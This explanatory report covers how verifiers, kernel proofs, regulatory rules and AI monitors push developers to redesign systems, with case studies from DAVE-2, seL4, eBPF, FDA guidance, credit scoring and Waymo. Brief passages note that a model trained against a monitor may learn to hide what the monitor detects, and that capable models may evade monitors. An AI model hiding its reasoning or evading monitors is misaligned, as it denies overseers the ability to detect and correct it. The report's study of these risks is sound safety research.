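# How the demands of safety assurance tools shape the design of the systems they assess

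## What does it mean for an assurance tool to shape a design?

Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of priorities for AI safety research, defines assurance as the process of determining whether a system performs as expected. An assurance tool is a method or program that produces evidence about whether a system is safe, such as an evaluation, a formal verifier, an interpretability method or a monitor. None of these tools works on every system. Some verifiers handle only certain kinds of network component, and a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes its reasoning down. A developer who wants the evidence may therefore have to build a different system from the one they planned. The assurance cost is the performance, computing power, money or time they give up by doing so.

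### Neural networks, transformers and chains of thought

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function, called the activation function, to the sum. If V is the list of values in one layer, the values in the next are f(WV + B), where W holds the weights, B holds the constants and f is the activation function. Without f, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula. One widely used activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

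A training algorithm sets the weights, adjusting them over many examples to reduce the network's errors. Developers choose the architecture, meaning how many layers there are, how they connect and what each computes. In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes input from every value in the previous layer. A convolutional layer, common in image processing, applies the same small filters across the whole image. A residual block passes a copy of its input around its computation and adds it to the result.

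The transformer is the architecture behind today's large language models. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its layers let each token draw on the tokens before it. The model produces one new token, adds it to the text and runs again. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Users once had to ask for it by telling a chatbot to think step by step. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reasoning models learn during training to write a chain of thought first, and the training favours whatever reasoning helps them reach a good final answer.

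### What each kind of tool tries to establish

In an evaluation, evaluators give the system a set of tasks or situations and record what it does. The evidence covers only the cases they tried, so it is uncertain how well it applies to real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, calls this weakness the "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be after release.

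Formal verification means proving that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set, including inputs nobody has tried. The property consists of a condition on the input and a condition on the output, and the verifier must show that whenever an input meets the first, the network's output meets the second. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of this kind for prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One was that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Researchers more often study local robustness, which means that small changes to an input, such as a little noise on a photograph of a stop sign, never change the answer. A proof covers only the property and the inputs someone has written down. Singapore AISI judges that such methods cannot yet give strong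 assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models.

Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal computations represent and do. Safety researchers hope to use it to find internal signs of problems, such as deception, that behavioural tests would miss. In monitoring, an overseer, often another AI model, checks a system for signs of misbehaviour while it runs. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists four places to look: internal activations (the numbers a network computes along the way), the chain of thought, actions in the outside world, and messages between AI systems. OpenAI's researchers define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a system's behaviour. This depends on both the monitor and the system, so a developer can raise monitorability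 by changing either.

### Three routes from a tool to a design

The clearest small-scale demonstrations come from Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*. They rebuilt two existing networks to suit particular verifiers: DAVE-2, which steers a car from camera images, and DroNet, which guides a drone. They removed or shrank layers, then used a technique called distillation to train each simplified network to imitate the original's outputs.

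Sometimes a tool cannot accept a system at all. The verifier ReLuplex, as the team used it, handled only fully connected layers, so the team removed the five convolutional layers at the start of DAVE-2. ReLuplex then proved all ten of the safety properties they had generated, in less than a minute each. Each property required that images almost identical to a given test image produce a steering angle within 10 degrees of the correct one. But the rebuilt network's outputs differed from the original's by a mean squared error of 0.062, well above the maximum of 0.01 that the team set elsewhere in the same study.

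Such exclusions can be short-lived. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier in the field's 2026 annual competition, supports convolutional layers, residual connections and transformers, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. But a verifier that supports a type of layer may still fail to finish a proof about a large network made of it, and the organisers still call neural network verification "an open problem".

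A tool may also accept a system but take too long or return an inconclusive answer. The verifier Neurify could run on the original DAVE-2, but it needed more than 5.6 hours on average for each property, and all ten checks ended in "unknown". Shriver and colleagues searched for a version that Neurify could settle within three hours per property while keeping the error under 0.01. Removing two fully connected layers was enough. This reduced the number of neurons only slightly, from 82,669 to 81,405, but Neurify could then prove all ten properties, and the error was 0.003. Small changes can matter this much because, in the worst case, a straightforward encoding of a network with n ReLU neurons splits the proof into 2<sup>n</sup> separate problems.

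Developers can also keep the architecture unchanged and train the system to do well on the tool's own measure. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) trains one network to classify images and a second to produce the numbers used to calculate a bound on the first one's worst-case error. Training the two together gives the classifier weights suited to this method of proof. The tool has therefore influenced what the network learned, which inspecting the architecture alone would not reveal.

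### Checkable is not the same as passing

A system is checkable if the tool can reach a verdict on it, and it passes if the verdict is favourable. A system can be checkable without passing, as happened with DroNet. The verifier ERAN, in the configuration the team used, did not support residual blocks, so the team removed two of DroNet's three blocks and its opening layers, and took the bypass out of the remaining block. ERAN could then process all 20 of the properties for the drone, in roughly ten minutes each. It returned "true" for eight and "false" for twelve.

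Some of those twelve results may reflect a failed proof rather than a real fault, because ERAN overestimates the set of outputs a network can produce. The results also apply directly only to the rebuilt drone network. Neither a pass nor a failure automatically carries over to the original, because distillation does not guarantee that the two networks compute the same function. Still, redesigning the network for checkability achieved its purpose by giving the developers answers, mostly unwelcome, that they could not get before.

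Designing for a pass is riskier, because a system can pass a test without having the quality the test is meant to measure. One rebuilt version of DAVE-2, with 11 neurons, passed all ten checks within seconds, but its error of 0.062 made it too inaccurate to replace the original. The checks limit how far the steering angle may stray from the correct one near particular images, so on a straight road, a network that ignored the camera and always steered straight ahead would also pass.

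The risk of designing a system to satisfy an assurance tool depends on the tool. If a verifier is sound, its proofs hold no matter how developers arrived at the network, and the only danger is choosing the wrong property to prove. A monitor gives no such guarantee, because a model trained to satisfy it may learn to hide what the monitor is meant to detect. Singapore AISI warns that using monitor outputs as a training signal can make the monitor less reliable.

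### Would the designers have chosen otherwise?

An assurance tool shapes a design when the designers would have chosen otherwise if the tool had not existed, or if they had not needed its evidence. If they would have made the same choice anyway, the tool did not shape the design, even if the design suits it.

The dates suggest that verifiers' needs did not make the ReLU activation function popular, though someone who read only the early literature on neural network verification, where it appears constantly, might suppose they did. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used ReLU in their 2012 image classifier "to make training faster", as they put it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. A graph from their paper, reproduced in Fleuret's *Rectifiers*, shows a ReLU network reaching a 25 per cent training error on a standard set of small images six times faster than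 a network using tanh, an older S-shaped activation function. Five years later, Katz and colleagues described ReLUs as already "very widely used" and built their verifier around them, so the component's popularity shaped the tool. An engineer who needs a proof today may still choose ReLU to suit the verifier, but that has to be shown case by case.

The same caution applies to written reasoning. Models that reason at length in text are convenient to monitor, but developers have reason enough to want the extra intermediate steps for performance, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits them with large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. UK AISI's researchers therefore treat text-based reasoning as a property of current systems that may not last. Monitoring would shape the design if a developer turned down a better-performing architecture to keep the reasoning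 readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, and *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, urges them to preserve the means of oversight "by design". These recommendations show what researchers want, but they aren't evidence that any company has acted on them.

The best available evidence that a tool caused a design change is probably a matched pair of systems, one from before the tool's demands and one from after. A reason the designers recorded at the time is also useful, more so than one they gave later. The rebuilt DAVE-2 provides a matched pair, since the team changed it for the verifiers and kept the original for comparison. However, the team were researchers, not a car manufacturer with a product to sell, so the case shows what the verifiers required but not whether anyone would pay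 for it commercially. Designers may also make the same change for several reasons. A smaller network is easier to verify, but it also takes less computing power and energy to run, and engineers were using distillation for those savings before anyone used it to help a verifier.

### The kinds of assurance cost

The most visible drawback is lost accuracy, such as the errors of 0.003 and 0.062 above, but this loss is not inevitable. *SafetyNets* (2017) presents a method for a customer to verify that a remote computer ran a network correctly, provided that the network can be expressed as an arithmetic circuit. That restriction did not reduce accuracy on digit and speech recognition.

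Making a system easier to assess can also take more computing power. Shriver and colleagues needed about 11 hours of training for each network they rebuilt. OpenAI found that a smaller language model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation each time it runs, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

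Results seldom include engineering time, though it can be considerable. Shriver's team wrote a separate translation program for each of their four verifiers and modified two of the verifiers as well. People also have to wait, both for the tool and for a slower system to respond. Finally, developers may give up features. The team had to cut the drone's camera image from 200 by 200 pixels to 10 by 10 before the verifier Planet could produce any result on DroNet within a day, and even then Planet completed only three checks.

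These burdens are hard to compare, partly because they come in different units. Some fall once, on the developer, while others recur with every use or fall on customers who get a less capable product. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) notes that timing matters too, because a company can abandon an architecture more easily early in research than later. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the additional computation and the slight loss of capability, and its comparison leaves out the time users spend waiting.

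Measuring what a system loses by being designed for assurance requires comparing it with the one its developers would otherwise have built, and usually nobody builds the second. DAVE-2 is unusual in having both versions. Large language models are expensive to train, so comparisons rest on few examples. OpenAI trained each model in its series only once and therefore could not measure how much the results vary by chance. The loss is also hard to judge without knowing what assurance the system gained. A proof that small changes to ten road images cannot upset the steering provides a different kind of assurance from a monitor that catches most but not all deception, so a smaller loss does not by itself make one the better choice.

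## What have other industries given up to make systems checkable?

The rebuilt driving networks were a research exercise that nobody had to sell. In other fields, developers have accepted restrictions on working products, including operating systems, medical software, credit scores and self-driving cars. Some recorded what they gave up. Their experience also suggests how long such restrictions last once the tools improve.

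### seL4, a kernel written for its proof

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, which contains only the few functions that need this access and leaves the rest, such as most device drivers, to ordinary programs. In July 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code always behave as a written specification says. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues wrote in *seL4* (2009) that they believed this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. The proof shows, among other things, that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop. The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and 600 lines of assembly code work correctly.

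The proof shows that every step the C code can take matches a step that the specification allows. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are statements that must hold before and after every kernel operation. For example, any reference the kernel might use must point to an object of the expected type. The invariants took so much work because the team had to prove that no code anywhere in the kernel breaks them. A kernel is therefore easier to verify if each piece of its code can affect only a small part of memory.

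To keep the proof manageable, the team wrote the kernel in a restricted form of C. Programmers could not take the memory address of a local variable, a temporary value belonging to one function. The proof treats local variables as separate from the rest of memory, and passing their addresses could break that separation. This was the most far-reaching rule, because C programmers often use such addresses to return large results. The team also banned function calls through pointers, "goto" statements (which jump to another place in the code), and "switch" statements in which one case runs into the next. Klein and colleagues describe the result as a compromise between what made the proof easier and what the kernel's programmers would accept.

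Other restrictions affected the design as a whole. If something can interrupt a piece of code halfway through, a proof about that code must allow for everything that might happen during the interruption. The verified kernel therefore runs on a single processor core. While working, it ignores most interrupts (signals from devices that need attention) and checks for waiting ones only at a few chosen points. Heiser and Elphinstone (2016), in *L4 Microkernels*, add that verification ruled out the language C++ and discouraged optional variants, such as interchangeable schedulers. It also discouraged assembly code, which related kernels had used to speed up their most frequent operations.

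Some design choices in the seL4 kernel made verification easier but were made mainly for other reasons. seL4 makes applications supply the memory the kernel uses on their behalf, which simplifies the proof, but the team adopted this mainly to get precise guarantees about memory use. Earlier kernels in the same family, known as L4, already ignored most interrupts while working, because this improved average speed. The changes made during the proof show the effect of verification more clearly. The first stage led to about 500 changes in the specifications, roughly half to fix bugs and the rest to make verification easier. The second stage uncovered 144 defects in the kernel and led to 54 further code changes only to help the proof.

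### What seL4's proof cost

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. That is roughly 2.3 person-years of proof for every thousand lines of C, or 1.3 if one leaves out the nine person-years spent on reusable tools and methods. In a later paper, Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, put the total at $362 per line. They estimated that a team using the same methods on a new kernel would need eight person-years, or $127 per line. This is twice their estimate for an ordinary kernel of that size with no assurance. It is still well below the industry's rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a high-level security certification, which provides weaker evidence. (The 2009 paper gave $10,000, which the team later corrected as a misprint.)

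The team also had to repeat part of the proof whenever they changed the kernel. Adding an operation that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Adding a new kind of access right changed less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it upset invariants throughout the kernel.

The developers measured seL4's speed mainly by timing how long it takes to pass a short message between two programs, because systems built on a microkernel do this constantly. They compared it with OKL4, a related but unverified kernel, on the same hardware.

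| Version | Processor cycles per one-way message |
|---|---|
| OKL4, hand-written assembly code | 206 |
| OKL4, ordinary C code | 756 |
| seL4 in 2009, optimised C code, not yet verified | 224 |
| seL4 after verification exposed faults in that code | 259 |
| seL4 in 2014, verified | 227 |
| seL4 in 2014, best unverified version | 188 |

The verified version was about 10 per cent slower than its rival's assembly code and 21 per cent slower than the best unverified seL4. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but they did not think every small gain was worth the work of a new proof. The rise from 224 to 259 cycles, by contrast, came from checks added to fix a few faults that verification had uncovered in rare cases. Some of the earlier speed had therefore come from leaving out checks that the kernel needed.

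Verification worsened worst-case delays far more. The team calculated that a device might have to wait up to 481 microseconds for the kernel to respond to an interrupt, and estimated that a version that didn't need to be verified could bring this down to about 60, compared with 41 for QNX, a commercial system. They accepted the delay because closing the gap would have required many more points at which the kernel could be interrupted, and therefore many more invariants, "most of which would be hard and costly to prove".

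Heiser and Elphinstone nevertheless conclude that verification "has no significant drawbacks". They cite a time of 188 cycles, about 10 per cent faster than any other kernel they had measured on that hardware. But the project had reported the same figure in 2014 for its best unverified version, so it is weak evidence of how verification affects speed unless the team had verified that version in the meantime. The comparison with earlier attempts is more convincing. In the 1970s, the simplifications that made it possible to verify the UCLA Secure Unix kernel also made it about ten times slower.

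Some of the restrictions have lasted. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the kernel now runs in NIO's electric cars and in national security systems, and that the proofs have grown to well over a million lines. The proofs still apply only to a single core, although multi-core processors have long been standard. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that in 2026 verifiers completed the central proof, for one type of processor, of a long-awaited version that runs critical and less critical tasks together. Release 17.0.0, also from 2026, fixed security problems in unverified versions and in code that the proofs do not cover. Moving a difficult function outside the verified part makes the proof easier, but developers still have to get that function right.

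### Linux's ban on loops

Linux has a related problem because its kernel must run code written by other people. eBPF lets users load small programs into a running kernel, for instance to process network traffic. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that a verifier must first check whether each program is safe to run. A program that never finished could lock up the machine, and no method can determine for every possible program whether it will finish.

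The early verifier avoided this difficulty by rejecting any program that contained a loop. Instructions could only jump forwards, so a program with n instructions stopped after at most n steps. The verifier also limited programs to 4,096 instructions. It rejected many harmless programs because it could not confirm that even a loop that runs ten times would stop.

Programmers responded by "unrolling" their loops, having the compiler write out the repeated instructions once for every pass. A loop of 30 instructions that runs 100 times becomes 3,000 instructions, nearly three-quarters of the length limit. Oracle's *Notes on BPF (5)* warned that unrolling could fail, particularly when the number of passes depended on a value known only at run time, such as one read from a network packet.

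Both limits loosened in 2019. In April, *bpf: document the verifier limits* (2019), a patch to the kernel's documentation, still included the answer "It's not clear yet" to whether loops could be supported safely. Two months later, Starovoitov submitted *bpf: introduce bounded loops* (2019), which lets the verifier check that a loop ends by simulating its execution. The 4,096-instruction limit now applies only to users without special privileges. For everyone else, the verifier examines up to a million instructions. This limits the verifier's work rather than the program's length, so a program with many branches must be shorter because the verifier has to follow many paths through it.

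A later version of Linux added a ready-made loop function. eBPFChirp's *Loops and Iterators in eBPF* explains that programmers can use it for up to about eight million repetitions, because the loop runs inside the kernel's own code and its repetitions do not count towards the one-million limit. As with seL4's device drivers, the designers moved the difficult part out of the code that needed checking.

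Some programmers still write code to suit the verifier. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) reports that the developers of Cilium, a large networking project, regularly adjust their programs to get them accepted, and suggests splitting programs up or reorganising them so that they branch less. Zingerman (2026), in *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*, notes that nested loops can still exceed the limit, since the verifier works through them one pass at a time. The ready-made functions get round this, but programmers must rewrite ordinary loops in a special form to use them. Zingerman is working on a way to verify ordinary loops without following each pass.

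The extra work is hard to total because it is spread among everyone who writes eBPF programs, but the evidence that the verifier caused it is unusually good. Programmers unrolled their loops when the verifier rejected them, and the kernel's developers allowed loops again once the verifier could check them.

### Medical models that stop learning

Medical regulators have mostly restricted when an AI system may change and left its internal structure to the manufacturer. In the United States, a company that significantly modifies a medical device generally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A model that kept learning from patient data would soon differ from the one the FDA had reviewed, and the original test results would no longer describe it. The simplest solution is to freeze the weights before the review and release each update as a new version.

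Freezing a medical device's model so that it can be checked slows its improvement. The model may go on making a mistake that data from the patients it is used on could have corrected, and it may become less accurate when a hospital changes its scanners or begins to treat different kinds of patients. Measuring this loss would require running frozen and learning versions of the same device side by side. The learning version might not do better, since a model can also get worse if it learns from wrongly labelled cases.

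In December 2024 the FDA relaxed this arrangement by finalising guidance on "predetermined change control plans" for devices that use AI. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. The FDA can approve these changes as part of the original application, which is especially useful for devices designed to evolve, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024). The manufacturer can then avoid a new submission each time, whichever of the FDA's main approval routes it used (McDermott+, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*). Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) identifies the widening of the title from machine learning to AI in general as the most noteworthy change from the draft. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing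 Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

This only partly frees manufacturers, because they have to foresee the changes. A plan might allow a company to retrain a model on images from a new scanner if the new version passes the same tests as the old one. A plan would be much harder to write for a model whose changes depend on whatever data its patients produce. Still, the FDA can now assess a procedure for changing the model as well as the model itself.

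### Credit scores that can give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected credit applicant to a statement of the specific reasons. A lender using a neural network could identify which inputs lowered the score most, but those reasons might mislead the applicant. The network might give an applicant a lower score for having too many credit cards, then an even lower one if the applicant cancelled a card.

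A monotone network rules this out by guaranteeing that improving an input, while the others stay the same, never lowers the score. Each layer computes f(WV + B). To make the network monotone, the designer can arrange the inputs so that higher values are always better, for example by reversing the sign of the number of missed payments. The designer then allows no negative weights in W and chooses an activation function f that never decreases. Raising an input then never lowers any value in the next layer, and the same holds for every layer up to the final score.

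This method restricts the network more than the law requires. If f is ReLU and none of the weights is negative, the effect of each extra unit of an input can never shrink as the input rises. The network therefore cannot learn that an extra $10,000 of income matters much more for someone earning $20,000 than for someone earning $500,000. Designers can avoid this restriction by using a different activation function or a more complicated layer arrangement, so the demand for monotone scores affects the choice of architecture as well as the weights.

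How much accuracy a lender loses depends on its data. If the true risk of default falls steadily as each input improves, the restriction excludes only wrong answers, and it may improve accuracy by stopping the network from learning accidental patterns in a small set of past loans. But a monotone network cannot represent a relationship that reverses somewhere. For example, a sudden jump in income could be a warning sign in some groups of applicants. A fair comparison would train a monotone and an unrestricted network on the same loans and test both on later ones, though the result might not apply to another lender's customers.

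The duty to give reasons does not require lenders to use monotone networks or any other particular design. A lender may prefer software that estimates how much each input contributed to a score, which also works on unrestricted models. But such software explains only the score the applicant received, and does not guarantee that improving the named factor will help.

### Waymo's readable description of the road

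The robotaxi company Waymo once used many separate models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for reading traffic lights. Engineers could inspect what each model passed to the others. In a purely end-to-end design, one neural network turns sensor data into steering commands and learns everything in between.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixture of the two. The parts of its model communicate through embeddings, lists of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training, and the company can train all the parts together. The model also produces a compact, structured description of the scene, listing objects, their characteristics and the layout of the road.

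Waymo gives several reasons for keeping this description. While the car is driving, it helps the system check that a planned path is correct and safe. Calculating whether a path passes too close to a cyclist is simple if the system outputs the cyclist's position, but much harder if that position is encoded only in an embedding. The description also makes large-scale simulation more efficient, because a simulator can move a list of objects around without generating every camera image. Finally, it provides clear feedback for training and for the "Critic", a separate AI system that grades the car's driving.

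Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the company's separate validation layer "non-negotiable". The layer checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block an unsafe one. This check doesn't require knowing how the model arrived at the path. However, the layer is partly a learned system, so it provides far less certainty than seL4's proof. If the description of the scene left out a cyclist, any check that relied on that description would presumably miss the danger too.

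Waymo has not published how the structured description affects computing needs or driving quality. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found them "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". If that is true, Waymo gave up no usable alternative, but outsiders cannot check this without the test results. Axios also points out that Waymo would benefit from the standards it recommends because of its long head start. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, presents Waymo's earlier account as an attempt to build trust after its cars had killed pets.

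Some self-driving developers think a fixed description of the scene holds a system back. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, as saying that the company used to favour separate modules "because it was so much easier to debug", but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". Drivers constantly make small judgements, such as how sharply to brake to give a pedestrian more room, and Elluswamy argues that a network can learn them from examples better than engineers can write them down. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, these include "subtle value judgments". Elluswamy also argues that there is no clear boundary between perceiving a scene, predicting what will happen and planning a response. Any fixed list of objects may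 leave out something the planner needs, such as where a pedestrian is looking.

Wayve, a British company, emphasises adaptability. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Fortune (2025) that its car does not follow a map and that "none of this is hand-programmed". *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's summary of an interview with Kendall, reports that Wayve's system can adapt to a new city or type of vehicle in weeks. If Wayve is right, the main drawback of Waymo's approach is slower expansion, which a test of driving quality in one city would not reveal.

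Waymo's design addresses part of the objection, because the embeddings can carry information that the list of objects omits. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it appears, as the title of Understanding AI's article suggests. Both sides rely on large learned networks but differ over which readable outputs and separate checks to add.

It is also uncertain how far the need for checking shaped Waymo's design. The company had used readable outputs for years before it merged its models, so it may have kept them partly out of habit. Still, it kept them through a major redesign and named validation as a reason, while Tesla scrapped its modular code. Simulation may become a weaker reason for keeping them. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator that generates realistic camera and laser-sensor data, and if generating such data becomes cheap enough, engineers will be able to test a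 purely end-to-end system on a large scale too.

### Why frontier AI is a harder case

In most of these cases, someone could write down what the system had to do, and the requirement stayed much the same while the system changed. seL4's specification is about a third as long as its C code. An eBPF program must finish, and a credit score must not fall when an applicant's payment record improves. Even for the early aircraft collision-avoidance networks, engineers could express properties as conditions on inputs and outputs. Good driving is harder to define, which may be why Waymo's validation layer concentrates on physical limits and traffic laws.

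Nobody has a comparable specification for a general-purpose language model. Developers want it to be honest and to refuse dangerous requests, but they cannot state either requirement precisely enough for a program to check it in every conversation. They can specify narrower rules, for example that an AI agent must never send files outside a company's network. Extending such rules to everything a model does would probably take a great deal of work. Heiser reports that the effort to verify a kernel grows with the square of the length of its specification, so a kernel with a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. Neural networks may not follow the same pattern.

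Developers also made these sacrifices because someone required the assurance or would pay for it. The Linux kernel will not run a program that fails verification, and a medical device company cannot sell its product in the United States without satisfying the FDA. seL4 found customers in defence, where a security failure can be worse than a slow response. Waymo's choice was the closest to voluntary, though it needs the trust of passengers and regulators to stay in business. Customers of frontier AI companies, however, mostly pay for capability. A company that accepted a weaker or more expensive model to keep it checkable could lose them to a competitor that did not, and nothing like the Linux verifier would block the competitor's model.

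The tools in these cases also had time to improve, because the C language and the basic form of eBPF programs changed slowly. Each improvement to a verifier remained useful and often allowed developers to drop a restriction, though progress was uneven, as seL4's wait for a multi-core proof shows. Frontier models change much faster, and an assurance tool built for one generation may not work on the next. Monitoring could even become harder as models improve, because more capable models may get better at evading their monitors, a problem the eBPF verifier does not face with loops.

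## Why are formally verified neural networks small and mostly built from ReLU?

Most of the neural networks that researchers have formally verified are tiny by current standards, and most use ReLU as their activation function. This is largely because the work needed to verify a network can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and ReLU is easier to reason about than smoother functions. But researchers also tend to pick networks that are already small, and in the best-known case the engineers had made them small for another reason, so the pattern does not show that verifiers caused the designs.

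### The search for a counterexample

Verifying a network f means proving that f(x) satisfies a property P for every input x in a set C. In the earlier stop sign example, C contains every slightly altered version of one photograph, and P is the property that "stop sign" scores higher than any other label.

Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, an input in C that breaks the property. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reduce this search to minimizing a single number. For example, to check that "stop sign" always scores higher than "speed limit", one adds a final layer that subtracts the second score from the first. The property holds if the lowest difference over all of C is positive, and if it is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample.

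Trying inputs one at a time cannot prove the property, because C contains infinitely many of them if pixel values can vary continuously.

### Two cases for each neuron

A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Both cases are linear, so once the verifier assumes a case for every neuron, the whole network becomes one linear formula. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, can then find the formula's lowest value.

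Many neurons have only one possible case. Before searching, the verifier calculates a range for each z over all the inputs in C. A neuron whose z lies between 1 and 3 is always on, and one whose z lies between −4 and −1 is always off. If the range includes both negative and positive values, the neuron is undecided. k undecided neurons have up to 2<sup>k</sup> combinations of cases, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and more than a million billion for fifty. Many combinations are impossible because the neurons depend on the same inputs, but the verifier still has to rule them out.

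The number of undecided neurons therefore matters more than the size of the network. In their report on the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a program that adds undecided neurons to a network without changing the function it computes. This makes the same property harder to prove.

### What verifiers lose by approximating

To avoid checking every combination, verifiers replace each undecided neuron with a simpler approximation. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between −2 and 3. The graph of ReLU is flat from z = −2 to z = 0, then rises to a height of 3 at z = 3. The straight line joining its two ends is 3(z + 2)/5. The approximation allows any output that is at least 0, at least z and no higher than this line, so the possible pairs of input and output form a triangle.

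Linear programming can handle the triangle because its edges are straight. But at z = 0 the true output is 0, while the triangle allows any value up to 3 × 2/5 = 1.2. A narrower range gives a smaller error, at most 0.6 if z lies between −1 and 1.5. If z lies between 1 and 3, the neuron is linear, so no triangle is needed and there is no error.

Bunel and colleagues describe an exact encoding in which each neuron has a switch that is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Requiring whole numbers makes the problem hard to solve. Allowing fractions makes it easy but less exact, and produces the same triangle. In the first example, at z = 0, a switch set to 0.4 permits an output of 1.2, although the true output is 0.

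This approximation includes every output the network can produce, but may also include impossible ones. A property that holds for the approximation therefore also holds for the real network. If the property fails for the approximation, the apparent counterexample may not exist in the real network, which is how ERAN could have returned "false" for properties that the drone network satisfies.

The errors build up from layer to layer. Suppose one neuron receives z, a second receives z − 1, and the next layer calculates y by subtracting the second output from the first. As z goes from −2 to 3, the true value of y stays between 0 and 1. Using a triangle for each neuron widens the calculated range to between −0.8 and 1.8, because the triangles allow one output to be too high while the other is correct.

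Now suppose y goes into another ReLU neuron. Since y is never actually negative, this neuron is always on and should cause no error. But the verifier has only the wider range, so it must treat the neuron as undecided and use another triangle. At y = 0, that triangle allows an output of about 0.55 when the true output is 0. In a deep network, the ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

Verifiers recover the lost precision by splitting an undecided neuron into its "on" and "off" cases, neither of which needs the triangle. They calculate a lower bound for each case, discard any case whose bound rules out a counterexample, and split the remaining ones again. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers were versions of this method, called branch and bound, and made verification almost a hundred times faster by improving the bounds and the choice of splits. The best tools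 in 2026 still use branch and bound, now on graphics processors.

### Why smooth functions are harder

Splitting a ReLU neuron once removes its error, but no number of splits does this for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Between z = 0 and z = 3, a straight line joining the ends of the sigmoid curve is about 0.09 too low in the middle. Splitting the range in half reduces this error to about 0.02 in each half, and further splits reduce it again.

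A small error is often harmless because most properties hold or fail by some margin, but in borderline cases a verifier could go on splitting indefinitely. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the French verifier PyRAT as always reaching a true or false answer for ReLU networks, given enough time. Its developers do not promise this for other activation functions.

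GELU, an activation function common in transformers, looks like a rounded ReLU. It multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal random variable is below z. The curve dips slightly below zero when z is negative, and it bends upward in some places and downward in others, so the verifier needs different straight-line bounds for different parts of it.

Softmax is even harder to verify. Transformers use it to set how much the other tokens affect each token's representation. It turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so every weight depends on every score. A verifier that bounds each weight separately loses the connection between them. The transformer then multiplies the weights by other numbers that also depend on the input, and that product is not linear. Replacing every GELU in a transformer with ReLU would therefore leave much of the difficulty.

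### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Before 2017, verifiers that could handle a whole network worked only on networks with very few neurons. According to Katz and colleagues, one method for sigmoid networks was limited to 20 hidden neurons (those between the input and the output). Their own verifier, Reluplex, raised the limit to 300 ReLU neurons by avoiding most of the splits into cases where a neuron is active or inactive.

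Reluplex extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming. It starts with trial values for every neuron and temporarily lets some of them violate the ReLU rule that a neuron's output equals max(0, z). It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times. Often it needed to split only about a tenth of the neurons. Katz and colleagues compared it with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, with a limit of four hours for each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each, while none of the other solvers solved more than three.

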